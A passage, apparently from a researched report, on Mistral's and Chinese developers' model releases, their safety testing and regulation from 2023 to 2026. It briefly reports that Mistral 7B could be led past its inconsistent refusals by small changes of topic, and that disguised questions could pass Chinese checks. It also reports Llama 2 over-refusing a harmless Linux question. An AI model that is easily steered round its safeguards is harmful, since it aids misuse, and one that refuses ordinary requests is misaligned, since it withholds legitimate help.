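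They also chose a small model, with 7.3 billion parameters. Repeating Meta's pre-training of LLaMA-7B would have taken about three and a half days on a cluster of 1,000 GPUs. Mistral did not disclose how much text it used, but even ten times Meta's computing would have taken only about five weeks on such a cluster, which a new company could rent. In its release announcement, *Mistral 7B* (2023), the company thanks CoreWeave, an American cloud provider, and the operators of Leonardo, a publicly funded supercomputer in Italy.

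Much of the method was public too. In an ordinary language model, each token can draw on every earlier token, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Mistral used a known alternative, sliding window attention, in which each layer draws on only the previous 4,096 tokens. Information can still travel further, because each layer builds on the results of the one before, which already include information from earlier text. With 32 layers, the theoretical reach is 32 × 4,096, or about 131,000 tokens. Sliding window attention doubled the speed on a text of 16,000 tokens. For the chat version, Mistral fine-tuned the model on instruction datasets publicly available on Hugging Face.

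Mistral reported that Mistral 7B beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark in its own tests. Small differences deserve little weight, because Mistral's published scores for the same model vary. Its October paper gives Mistral 7B 60.1% on the MMLU exam, and its next paper gives 62.5%. People who compared anonymous answers on an outside website also favored Mistral's model, though less strongly. They preferred the chat version of Mistral 7B 5,020 times and Llama 2 13B 4,143 times.

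Mistral wanted to offer "a credible alternative to the emerging AI oligopoly", and it had new investors and was preparing a commercial service. There is no sign that a competitor's launch determined when it released the model. Mistral chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which let businesses use the model without the extra conditions that Meta's licence set for very large companies.

### Mixtral

On 8 December Mistral posted a link to an 87-gigabyte download with no explanation, which Willison called "a neat marketing trick" at the time. It published a description three days later. In between, the company announced €385 million of new funding at a valuation above €2 billion.

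The download contained Mixtral 8x7B, a "mixture of experts". Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, explain the design. In each layer, Mistral replaced one large block of the network with eight parallel blocks, the experts. A small component called the router scores the eight for each token, sends the token to the best two and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the one with the higher score:

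y = Σ G(x)ᵢ · Eᵢ(x), with G(x) = Softmax(Top2(x · W))

Here x is the token's current representation, Eᵢ is the i-th expert, and W holds the router's learned weights. Top2 keeps only the two highest scores, and Softmax turns them into proportions that add to one. The other six experts get a weight of zero, so the computer can skip them.

Mixtral has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token, so it needs about as much computation per token as a 13-billion-parameter model. It still has to keep all its parameters in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. The name "experts" is a bit misleading. Mistral found that the router chose experts in nearly the same pattern for biology abstracts as for philosophy papers. Its choices showed clearer patterns for syntax, such as indentation in code.

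Mixtral roughly matched GPT-3.5, scoring 70.6% on MMLU against 70.0%. The paper's claim that Mixtral's chat version surpassed Claude 2.1 rests on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers and models are rated as in chess. On 22 December, Mixtral had 1,121 points and Claude 2.1 had 1,117, which by the usual formula means Mixtral would win about 50.6% of their contests. Two older versions of Claude ranked above Mixtral. GPT-4 Turbo had 1,243 points and would win about two in three contests against Mixtral.

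Epoch AI's *Mixtral 8x7B* page gives the model 113 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 117 for Claude 2 and 122 for the original GPT-4. Mixtral ranked fifth of the 33 models then on the index. The Decoder concluded in *Mixtral 8x7B is currently the best open source LLM, says Mistral* (2023) that many organisations could now reach the level of GPT-3.5 fairly easily, but that nobody had matched GPT-4.

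Mistral's new paid service offered Mistral Medium alongside Mixtral, and the company described Medium as the better model. Like Meta's rivals, Mistral had begun to withhold weights for commercial reasons, and it did not release Medium's.

### What testing came first

Mistral's September announcement included benchmark scores for reasoning, mathematics and code, but none for safety. Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, asked the model 178 questions and found that it readily answered many harmful ones, including questions about violence, drugs and discrimination. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* reported his results and its own similar tests. The model refused some requests, but inconsistently, and a small change of topic or target could get it to answer.

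Röttger mainly criticized Mistral's lack of disclosure. He said the company had either run no safety evaluations or decided not to publish them, and that a well-funded company releasing a model for wide use should have said which. Mistral's announcement now states that the chat model "does not have any moderation mechanism". According to 404 Media, which compared archived copies of the page, Mistral added that sentence only after Röttger had posted his findings.

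In the October paper, Jiang and colleagues reported that the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in their test when given a system prompt they had written telling it to avoid harmful content. A system prompt is a short instruction that an application places before the user's messages. The result is weaker evidence of safety than a perfect score suggests, because they did not report how many prompts the model declined without the instruction, or whether a determined user could get around it. Anyone running the model privately can also leave the instruction out.

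Mistral took excessive refusal seriously. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, using its recommended system prompt, declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Mistral's model, using Mistral's own system prompt, answered correctly. However, that prompt lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, from 6.84 to 6.58.

Jiang and colleagues also had the model classify prompts and answers as acceptable or harmful. On a balanced set assembled by Mistral, it recognised 95.6% of the acceptable items, and 99.4% of the items it passed were acceptable, implying that it let through roughly one in 170 harmful items. Developers could choose whether to use this classification as a filter in their applications.

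Mistral generally argued that the people who build an application should choose its guardrails and tone instead of inheriting a distant provider's choices. This argument has some merit, since a crime novelist's writing tool and a school's homework helper need different rules. Mistral again called system-level guardrails critical in *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), which introduced a filtering service for its customers.

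The argument works for an honest business, which has customers and a reputation to protect, but not for someone who downloads the weights to misuse them, because that person is the application developer. Safety training wouldn't stop a skilled misuser either, as Llama 2's openly available base models had already shown, but it would add some work. The stronger criticism of Mistral is that it could have measured what its models could do, whether the safeguards were going to be in the model or the application.

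Mistral published two bias tests for Mixtral. On one, a set of questions designed to expose social stereotypes, Mixtral answered 56.0% correctly and Llama 2 70B answered 51.5%. The other measured whether the model wrote more positively about some groups than others. Neither tested for dangerous abilities. Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) warned that without a suitable prompt "the model will just follow whatever instructions are given". The warning was clear, and this time it was in the written announcement from the start, but the weights had already been public for three days.

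### The dispute over the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft regulated AI according to its use and set strict duties for some uses, such as screening job applicants. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of foundation models, regardless of how customers used the models. Parliament and the national governments were close to a final text in November when France, Germany and Italy objected.

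In a joint paper, the three governments proposed to regulate the uses of AI and leave foundation models to codes of conduct, an arrangement they called mandatory self-regulation. Developers would have to publish model cards describing each model's abilities and limits. The EU would impose no penalties at first but could introduce them later if companies kept breaking the codes.

This was close to what Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted. Mensch argued publicly that the Act should deal with the safety of products. He said governments ban malware but don't regulate the C programming language, even though it can be used to write malware. Both companies also feared that heavy duties on models would favour large American firms, which could afford the lawyers. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had good access to their governments. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised Mistral and held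 shares in it. All three governments had their own reasons for wanting a European competitor to OpenAI, so his role doesn't prove that Mistral wrote France's policy.

The comparison with C is weaker than it sounds, because a programming language does nothing until somebody writes a program, whereas a trained model already contains knowledge and skills that its developer may not have discovered. Supporters of the Parliament's version argued that a small firm that buys access to a model cannot inspect its training data or retrain it, so rules that bind only applications would put the duty on the people least able to carry it out.

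Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December, the day Mistral posted the link to Mixtral, and kept binding rules for foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose models. Every developer of such a model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document the model for regulators and for the businesses that build on it. Developers of open models are exempt from much of the documentation. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including evaluations, adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents, even if the model's weights are open. A later Code of Practice added detail, including a minimum time for outside testing.

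The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, Mixtral would have reached that threshold after about 130 trillion tokens of training. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion. The heavier duties therefore posed no threat to any model Mistral released in 2023, but they could affect the much larger models it said it was already training.

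In February 2024, less than twelve weeks after the deal, Mistral released a new flagship model, Mistral Large, with closed weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled because they had been told for months that lighter rules would protect an independent and open European developer.

### Where the companies stood by late 2026

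Aleph Alpha and Stability AI both stopped competing to build leading language models. In 2024 Aleph Alpha turned to PhariaAI, software that helps companies and public bodies run AI systems, including other developers' models. Stability AI's founder resigned as chief executive that March, and under new investors the company focused on images, video and sound.

Mistral kept developing models and grew much larger. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion in a round led by Samsung, at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Its largest model, Large 4, has about a trillion parameters, of which about 52 billion are active for each token. Mistral says the model leads Western open-weight models on one widely used index but trails the best open Chinese models.

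Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October through an interface that it monitored and that automatically blocked malicious requests. It gave selected cybersecurity firms and state authorities a separate private interface to examine the model's hacking abilities more deeply, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. It published the weights on 29 October. The model was still in training during the preview, so the partners, like ARC with GPT-4, may have examined a weaker version than the one the public received.

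Mistral acknowledged that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and reported that the unmodified model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests. The licence is more restrictive than Apache 2.0, which Mistral had used for Large 3 less than a year earlier, because a business that wants to offer Large 4 to others as a service needs a separate agreement. According to news.at, Mistral's documents don't make clear whether Large 4 counts as a systemic-risk model. By the same approximation as before, a model with 52 billion active parameters reaches the systemic-risk threshold at around 32 trillion training tokens.

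Lample, now Mistral's chief scientist, told Journal du Net that some customers could get little or no access to closed models for defending their own systems, and that open weights would give them a tool that nobody could restrict. His colleague Pierre Stock added that cutting off access is much harder once copies have spread online. Mistral would also find it much harder to cut off access if someone discovered a serious fault in the model.

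## Chinese developers: Ernie Bot and the models that followed

Baidu, China's leading search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, once the government had approved it. China had binding rules for public chatbots by that month. Baidu's Chinese competitors also had to wait for approval, but they kept building models, at a rate of about two a week by one count.

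### A recorded demonstration

Tsinghua University launched ChatGLM in the same week, as Stanford HAI noted, but investors were watching Baidu. Its shares had risen almost 15% in February on the news that it would soon have a rival to ChatGPT. *Investors didn't think much of Baidu's ChatGPT-competitor debut* (Taylor, 2023) describes the presentation in Beijing, where Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, showed prerecorded demonstrations of Ernie Bot naming a company, writing a business newsletter, explaining economic theory and composing a poem based on a Chinese idiom.

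Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10% and closed 6.4% lower, a loss of around $3 billion. One fund manager complained that "so far it's all just PowerPoints". Google's shares had dropped five weeks earlier, after Bard made a mistake in an advertisement. Baidu avoided a similar public mistake by using recorded examples, but investors could not tell from them how well the product worked.

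Li claimed that Ernie Bot was close to ChatGPT and even to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two days earlier. He also admitted that it was "not perfect yet" and said Baidu was launching it anyway "because the market demands it". Li openly attributed the timing to the market, whereas OpenAI, Meta and Mistral left outsiders to guess how far competition had determined their release dates.

The launch was limited, because people needed an invitation code to use the chatbot. Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie* reports that it handled Chinese well, made factual errors and avoided political questions. Baidu was therefore already controlling political content in March, before the government published its draft rules for such products. From 31 March, more companies could sign up to test a version for businesses.

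### The models that followed

SenseTime, a company best known for facial recognition, and the online retailer Alibaba had both shown models by 12 April, according to Tech Newsday's *China drafts measures for managing generative AI services* (2023). The speech-technology company iFlytek followed in May with a model called Spark.

Other developers published their models' weights. The startup Baichuan released a 7-billion-parameter model in June, a 13-billion-parameter one in July, and a much larger model in August, according to KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch*. Alibaba also released open weights for its Qwen models before the end of the year, as did two young companies, 01.AI and DeepSeek, for their own models.

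People in China called the rush the "war of a hundred models". "A hundred" loosely meant "a great many", but counts of the models soon exceeded 100.

| Models | Period | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | 2020 to late May 2023 | Research institutes under the science ministry |
| 130 | 2019 to July 2023 | CCID Consulting |
| 238 | Up to October 2023 | A third-party report cited by Robin Li |
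| 20 | 2023 only | Stanford HAI |

The figure of 79 covers models with more than one billion parameters, about half of them open, according to Asia News Network's *China making headway in large-scale AI models* (2023). That is a low threshold, since the smallest LLaMA had seven billion. It is also a total for more than three years. Li and Baptista, in *China launched 79 AI large language models since 2020*, give the yearly figures:

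| Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 11 |
| 2021 | 30 | 30 |
| 2022 | 28 | 37 |
| 2023, to late May | 19 | 18 |

Sixty of the 79 models therefore predate 2023, and most of those predate ChatGPT. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, a review of 26 large Chinese models, emphasises how closely government, industry and universities worked together on them. ChatGPT gave Chinese developers a product to copy and a reason to hurry, but many already knew how to train a large model.

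CCID's count is probably the most useful for measuring the pace of releases during the year. Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023) reports that 64 of the 130 models CCID counted appeared between January and July. That leaves 66 from earlier years, close to the institutes' 60, so the two lists may be fairly similar. If so, about 45 of the 64 came out in June and July, or around five a week.

CCID also claimed that those 64 models were 67% of the large language models launched worldwide in the period. That would leave only about 32 for the rest of the world in seven months, whereas Stanford HAI found 109 American foundation models over the full year. CCID probably missed many foreign models, just as Stanford HAI missed many Chinese ones, so neither list is complete enough to show which country released more.

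The later figures are harder to interpret. When Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, released its Hunyuan model in September, one of its vice presidents said the model would compete with over 130 Chinese models, according to 451 Research's *Generative AI Digest* (2023). Li's figure for October was 238, which he took from a third-party report, according to Republic World's *Baidu CEO warns China's rush to develop AI models risks wasting resources* (2023). A hundred new models in a month is unlikely, so Tencent may have been repeating the July figure, or Li's source may have used looser criteria.

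### Robin Li's complaint

Li mentioned the 238 models to criticise them. At a forum in Shenzhen on 15 November, he called the repeated development of foundation models "a huge waste of social resources", according to *Chinese tech companies’ frenzy over AI large language models* (Deng, 2023). "We need 1 million AI-native applications, but we don't need 100 big models," he said. *Baidu CEO warns against resource waste in AI race* (Table.Media, 2023) adds that he had seen companies, and even cities, stockpiling chips and building data centres to train their own models from scratch, often without a sustainable business.

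He had an obvious interest, since Baidu already had a well-known model and stood to gain if other companies built applications on Ernie instead of training competing models. But the duplication was real, and local governments had encouraged it by offering developers public computing power.

The effort of the hundred or so Chinese developers may not have been wasted, since nobody could have known in 2023 which of them would matter. DeepSeek, then barely known, later became one of the most prominent. Baidu's early lead did not last. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that the company, facing fierce competition, would make Ernie Bot free.

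### The rules of 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) give the English text in *Translation*. A developer would have to submit a security assessment to the CAC and register its algorithm before offering a product to the public. The product's output would have to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and be "true and accurate". If the product gave a forbidden answer, the developer would have three months to prevent it from happening again, for example by retraining the model.

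No chatbot of 2023 could have met the accuracy rule. Even GPT-4 scored only about 60% on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

The comment period closed on 10 May, as Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*, record. The CAC and six other government bodies issued the final version on 10 July, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), and it took effect on 15 August. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) were milder than the draft in several ways:

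- The draft applied to research and development as well as to products. The final rules exempt organisations that do not offer a service to the public.
- Developers no longer had to guarantee that answers were true. They had to take "effective measures" to make them more accurate and reliable.
- The three-month deadline disappeared, and so did a specific range of fines, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.
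- The security assessment remained, but only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

In practice, that last phrase covers ordinary chatbots and image generators, though it sounds narrow. The ban on content such as incitement to subvert the state also remained.

### From invitation codes to the App Store

Before the approvals, companies could run only small public tests, according to *China's Baidu, others make ChatGPT-like bots publicly available* (2023), a Reuters report in Daily Sabah. Products for businesses did not need prior approval, so Baidu could recruit corporate testers while most of the public waited.

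On 31 August Baidu, SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu AI, which grew out of research at Tsinghua, opened their chatbots to the public. Baidu's Ernie Bot became the top free app in Apple's Chinese App Store that day. Fan (2023), in *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models*, names four more approved developers, for a total of eight: ByteDance, which owns TikTok, the startup MiniMax, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Some reports counted eleven. TechNode (2023) explains that the eight were all based in Beijing or Shanghai, while Huawei, Tencent and iFlytek, based elsewhere, were also preparing to launch. Alibaba was not among the eight, though it said it had completed its filing.

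Ernie Bot became fully available to the public 24 weeks after Baidu presented it. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-4, Baidu has not said when training ended, so the full interval between training and release is unknown. The model also changed during that time, and by August Baidu was promoting an improved version, 3.5.

MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes China's late start to heavy regulation, an explanation that is partly right. Baidu showed its chatbot five days before Google opened Bard, so it was not late in building one. But it limited initial access to invited users almost four weeks before the CAC published its draft rules, and Li had said that the product needed work. Earlier Chinese rules on synthetic media already called for security assessments, so legal caution may also have influenced the decision to limit access.

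Google kept Bard behind a waiting list for seven weeks. If Baidu had restricted Ernie Bot for the same length of time, it would have opened it in early May, which suggests that regulation accounted for about four of the five and a half months that access was restricted. This is only a rough guess, since Baidu might have needed longer than Google to prepare its product.

Waiting hurt Baidu less than it would have hurt an American company. OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in China, and regulators clamped down on the channels that provided it, as 451 Research notes. The rules also held back Baidu's domestic competitors. By contrast, OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-4 had not restrained its rivals or, as it turned out, Microsoft.

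An analyst at Morningstar told Reuters that the approved companies could now improve their products faster than the rest because they had more users to learn from. The rules delayed public access to chatbots but did not slow their development. CCID's count shows that developers kept training new models while they waited for approval.

Approvals came fairly quickly after August. The government approved more than 40 models in the first six months, according to The Decoder's *China's AI boom continues as 40 new models clear regulatory hurdles*, and the CAC had registered 190 by August 2024.

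### What the assessment tested

The written rules say little about how an assessment works. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced the process together from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. (The name is the pseudonym of a contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk.)

A developer first registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality. Before releasing a public chatbot, it must then submit its own test results and give officials at the CAC's provincial office accounts to try the model. If the officials dislike what they find, the developer fine-tunes the model and resubmits it, which can take several rounds.

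Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators treat registration as a licence, because they withhold acceptance until the model satisfies them. The interviews mostly support Sheehan on public chatbots, since a developer that never satisfies the CAC can never launch, even though it doesn't formally fail. The lawyers also said that the procedure kept changing, so the first eight developers may have gone through a different one in the summer of 2023.

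TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, published the most detailed account of the tests half a year after the first approvals, in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Baidu, Alibaba, SenseTime, Zhipu AI and Baichuan, which were themselves subject to the tests, helped draft the document.

It lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting separatism or harming the image of the state, though promoting terrorism, violence and pornography also comes under this heading. Nine are forms of discrimination. The others include breaches of copyright and privacy, damage to people's health, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. A developer has to run three main tests:

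1. It inspects at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be free of all 31 risks. It also checks a larger sample with automated methods, for which the pass mark is 98%.
2. It puts at least 1,000 questions to the model, drawn at random from a bank of 2,000 or more. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the former and no more than 5% of the latter.

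The limit on refusals stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that won't discuss China at all. The questions the chatbot should answer include some about the country's political system, history and heroes.

The drafters gave more weight to political and discrimination risks, each of which needs at least 50 questions in the bank, while every other risk needs at least 20. With a bank of 2,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten on a risk with the minimum of 20. There is no separate pass mark for each risk, so a model could give unacceptable answers to all ten and lose only one percentage point.

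Officials' own tests seem to have had the same emphasis. According to a 2024 Financial Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, many of the questions concerned politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping.

The Chinese tests overlap somewhat with those that American developers ran. OpenAI and Meta also checked their models for hateful, violent and discriminatory answers, and a Chinese chatbot that gave out bomb-making instructions would presumably fail the Chinese tests. But those tests cover single answers, not what a model can accomplish over many steps or with tools. ARC tested for this when it gave GPT-4 the means to run code and hire a worker.

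The TC260 document does mention such dangers, in one sentence. It says developers should pay attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and consider whether AI could help people write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The document sets no test, question bank or pass mark for these risks. Bit Wise points out in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that a draft national standard of May 2024 left the sentence out.

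According to the same explainer, the draft did not require red-teaming, so a model could pass by refusing a blunt question and still answer a disguised version of it. Developers had other defences, including filters on what users typed, and provincial officials often demanded higher scores than the written minimum. A separate Chinese standard covers deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems. The assessment requirements became a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

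Chinese officials in 2023 could keep a model off the market, whereas ARC and Google's internal reviewers could examine a model before its release but not block the release. An official with a test account could have looked for dangerous capabilities as well as forbidden opinions. But the people who checked Ernie Bot did so mainly for political reasons, and a model that passes a political check can still be useful to a criminal.

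### American chips and open models

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions in October 2023. Chinese developers responded by stockpiling chips. 01.AI, for example, said it had bought more than a year's supply of Nvidia chips in anticipation of further controls (Nunwick, 2023, *Baidu CEO warns businesses could be wasting resources racing to GenAI*).

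The controls did not prevent a large number of releases. A model needed only a billion parameters to enter the institutes' count, and even one the size of LLaMA-7B takes only days to pre-train on a large cluster. A chip shortage matters much more to a company that wants to train a model like GPT-4, so the controls probably affected the capability of the best Chinese models more than the number of models released. There is no good evidence that the controls delayed any particular release in 2023, and the approval process is a better explanation for Ernie Bot's delay.

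The government was also worried about supply. The TC260 document tells developers to assess whether they can keep obtaining the chips and software they rely on.

Chinese companies could save computing by fine-tuning an open Western model such as LLaMA instead of pre-training their own. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who founded 01.AI in 2023, warned against depending on such models. He told China Daily in June, in the article Asia News Network republished, that open models could not match the best foreign proprietary ones and would become "a ceiling" for Chinese companies. Foreign developers might also stop sharing their technology, and a model trained abroad might not suit Chinese users or Chinese law.

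The legal risk became more concrete in February 2024, when the TC260 document required companies that built services on someone else's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities. Some readers took this as a ban on Meta's models, but some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still get approval if it fine-tuned the foreign model enough. The draft standard in May dropped the requirement.

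Chinese developers could release open models more easily than public chatbots, because the 2023 rules apply to services for the public and do not mention publishing weights. People could download ChatGLM-6B from March 2023, more than five months before Zhipu AI was allowed to open its own chatbot to everyone. 01.AI published weights in late 2023 and received its approval early the next year.

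## Why the releases came so close together, and how the developers compare

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the day after a Stanford group published Alpaca and two days before Baidu presented Ernie Bot. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the Stanford group had fine-tuned Alpaca in three hours, starting from weights that Meta had announced less than three weeks earlier.

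Five explanations for the close timing of the releases fit at least some cases. ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted a chatbot. Several companies were holding back models they had already trained. Open weights had made new models cheap to produce. Investors were putting money into AI companies and wanted to see progress. The counts also include so many minor models that the pace looks faster than it was.

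ChatGPT went online on 30 November 2022, so it can't have caused any training that ended before then, but it could still have persuaded a company to release the trained model.

### Finished models and new ones

Developers had already trained GPT-4, the first Claude, LaMDA and PaLM when ChatGPT came out, so the race that followed could change when the public got access to them.

Google is the clearest case of a company that changed its plans. It had kept LaMDA in-house since 2021 but opened Bard within sixteen weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Vipra and Korinek say that Google also ended its long-standing practice of publishing AI papers freely and began holding them back until it had turned the research into products. Anthropic's stated reason for keeping Claude private no longer applied once millions of people were using ChatGPT. The evidence that OpenAI changed its plans for GPT-4 is much weaker.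 OpenAI was already working on a deployment plan in August 2022, and it might well have released the model in spring 2023 even without competitors.

A backlog of unreleased models can explain one burst of releases but not a fast pace that lasts all year, because each company can release its old models only once. After the spring of 2023, developers had to supply new models, and some held these for much less time before releasing them. Meta released Llama 2 in the month its training ended, and Anthropic probably held Claude 2 for less than four months.

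The same reasoning applies to launches that look like replies to each other. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5.5, and about an hour later OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, according to Báo Mới's *Cuộc đua AI Trung Quốc tăng tốc*, a Vietnamese article that draws on the South China Morning Post. Nobody can train a model in an hour, so OpenAI must have had both ready, and either timed their release to follow Anthropic's or happened to have picked the same day.

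Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala came from developers who started after Meta released LLaMA, worked for days or weeks, and spent hundreds of dollars on computing. Access to LLaMA's weights almost completely explains these releases. ChatGPT's popularity may explain why so many groups wanted to build an assistant, but without LLaMA they would have had a much weaker starting point. The developers behind GPT-4, Claude and Bard didn't need Meta's model, so access to its weights can't explain those releases.

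The developers of Mistral 7B, MPT and Falcon pre-trained their models from scratch, which takes longer. Mistral released its first model five months after its founding, which was fast for a new company. An established team that already had a cluster could move faster, since the computing for a seven-billion-parameter model takes only days. Any new models that ChatGPT inspired would therefore have started to arrive in the spring of 2023 and should have become common by the summer. LLaMA came too early to be one of them, because Meta had probably begun work on it around September 2022.

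The Chinese data fit this timetable. Most of the models CCID Consulting counted in the first seven months of 2023 probably came out in June and July, seven or eight months after ChatGPT. China Daily (2023) also gives two local reasons: supportive government policy and a large mobile market whose users readily try new products. Both existed before ChatGPT, so they help explain why so many companies joined the rush, but not why it began when it did.

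Developers needed new investment to pay for much of this. Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023 and released its model in September, which is consistent with the investment having made the model possible. Anthropic, by contrast, had trained the first Claude before Google invested in the company. By mid-2023 large technology companies had invested in most of the leading independent laboratories. Vipra and Korinek list such investors in two younger developers of language models: Microsoft and Nvidia in Inflection AI, and Nvidia, Oracle and Salesforce in Cohere.

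There is less evidence that impatient investors determined particular release dates. Mistral raised its first round before it had a model to show. Anthropic closed a funding round five days before it launched Claude, so those investors had not waited for a public product. Shareholders in Google and Baidu sold after seeing the companies' chatbots, which suggests that a hasty launch could do as much harm as a late one. When Robin Li said the market demanded Ernie Bot, he could equally have meant investors or customers.

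Funding and demand are also hard to separate as causes. Investors became keener on language models largely because they had seen ChatGPT's success, so for companies founded in 2023, funding was mostly how that demand led to new models.

### Clusters and counts

Some clusters have a simpler cause. An approval date or a conference can put several releases in one week without adding any to the year's total. Four Chinese companies opened their chatbots to the public on 31 August 2023 because the government had just approved them. KrASIA describes two launches on 25 July 2025, by StepFun and Alibaba, and two more three days later, by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba again, all around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In early 2026 Chinese companies were hurrying to launch models over the Lunar New Year holiday, according to an article published by the World Internet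 Conference (2026).

Generous counting can make releases appear to rise without causing any, so the test is whether the rise remains under a stricter definition. Stanford HAI's count still doubles when it excludes models that nobody outside their developers could use. But the leading edge did not advance every few days, since no model overtook GPT-4 in 2023. In China, counts from the same summer differed widely depending on the definition. CCID found 130 large models by July 2023, while the Internet Society of China, cited by China Daily at the end of August, found just over 80.

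The well-known launches of March 2023 and the larger rise in the annual number of releases have different explanations. Most of the models launched that March were already finished, and some developers released theirs sooner because of ChatGPT. The annual rise came mainly from open-weight models. Some of these were inexpensive derivatives and others were newly funded work, but the proportions are unknown.

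### Three groups of developers

Developers in the United States, Europe and China faced different limits in 2023. The table shows distance from GPT-4 in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the original GPT-4 scores 122. The only comparison for China on that index is from a later date. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* describes a chart of the index in which Chinese open models start to catch up markedly with the leading closed ones in mid-2024.

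| | Large US developers | European entrants | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release in the chatbot race | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022; the other four companies by 21 March 2023 | StableLM, 19 April 2023; Mistral 7B, 27 September 2023 | ChatGLM-6B and, by invitation, Ernie Bot, March 2023; approved chatbots from 31 August |
| Form of access | Products and interfaces; Meta released weights | Open weights from Mistral and Stability AI; paid access from Aleph Alpha | Approved chatbots, and open weights from several companies |
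| Distance from GPT-4 | Claude 2: 5 points behind; LLaMA-13B: 37 behind | Mixtral 8x7B: 9 points behind | Baidu claimed to be close; open models began catching up markedly in mid-2024 |
| Published safety testing | From OpenAI's detailed system card to a few automatic tests of LLaMA | None with Mistral 7B at launch; a short prompt test two weeks later | Developers reported test results to the regulator |
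| Main constraint | Reputation and the company's own judgement of risk | Money and computing power | Government approval; advanced chips for the largest models |

Developers in the same column often differ as much as developers in different columns. OpenAI spent about seven months preparing GPT-4 for release, while Meta, also an American company, released LLaMA within about three weeks of training it. On the index, Claude 2 and LLaMA-13B are 32 points apart, more than three times the gap between GPT-4 and Mixtral. This overstates how far Meta was behind, because it also had a stronger LLaMA with 65 billion parameters. Anthropic had large backing but was not otherwise a large company.

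Mistral gave away small models, which made it more like Meta than Aleph Alpha. Aleph Alpha sold access to closed models, much as OpenAI did. In China, anyone could already download Zhipu AI's small model while Baidu was waiting for approval to open its chatbot to the public.

A company's business model is therefore a better predictor than its country of whether it releases its models' weights. Companies that sold their best model kept the weights private, while those that were behind, or that earned their money elsewhere, had more reason to release them. According to Vipra and Korinek, Meta tried to become the main player among open developers because it was not the first mover, and it expected improvements made by others to help its own business, especially advertising. Li had argued for closed models, but The Decoder reports that Baidu released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025 under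 pressure from successful open competitors.

Government approval is the only constraint in the table that depended on a developer's country. Every public chatbot in China needed it, and no American or European developer faced anything similar before release, except Google, which had trouble with the Irish privacy regulator.

*China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, describes computing power as still scarce in China because of export restrictions, and says that Chinese firms have responded with innovations of their own. The Decoder calls their use of mixture-of-experts designs a direct response to the American controls. That can be only part of the reason, because Mistral had chosen the same design in 2023 and could buy any chips it could afford. The design also lowers the cost of computation,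 which appeals to any developer with less money than OpenAI.

By 2026 Chinese companies had also found ways around part of the shortage. The delivery company Meituan trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on Chinese chips, and the analyst Paul Triolo said this would have been "inconceivable" in October 2022, when the controls began (Fortune, 2026).

### Why the frontier has few companies

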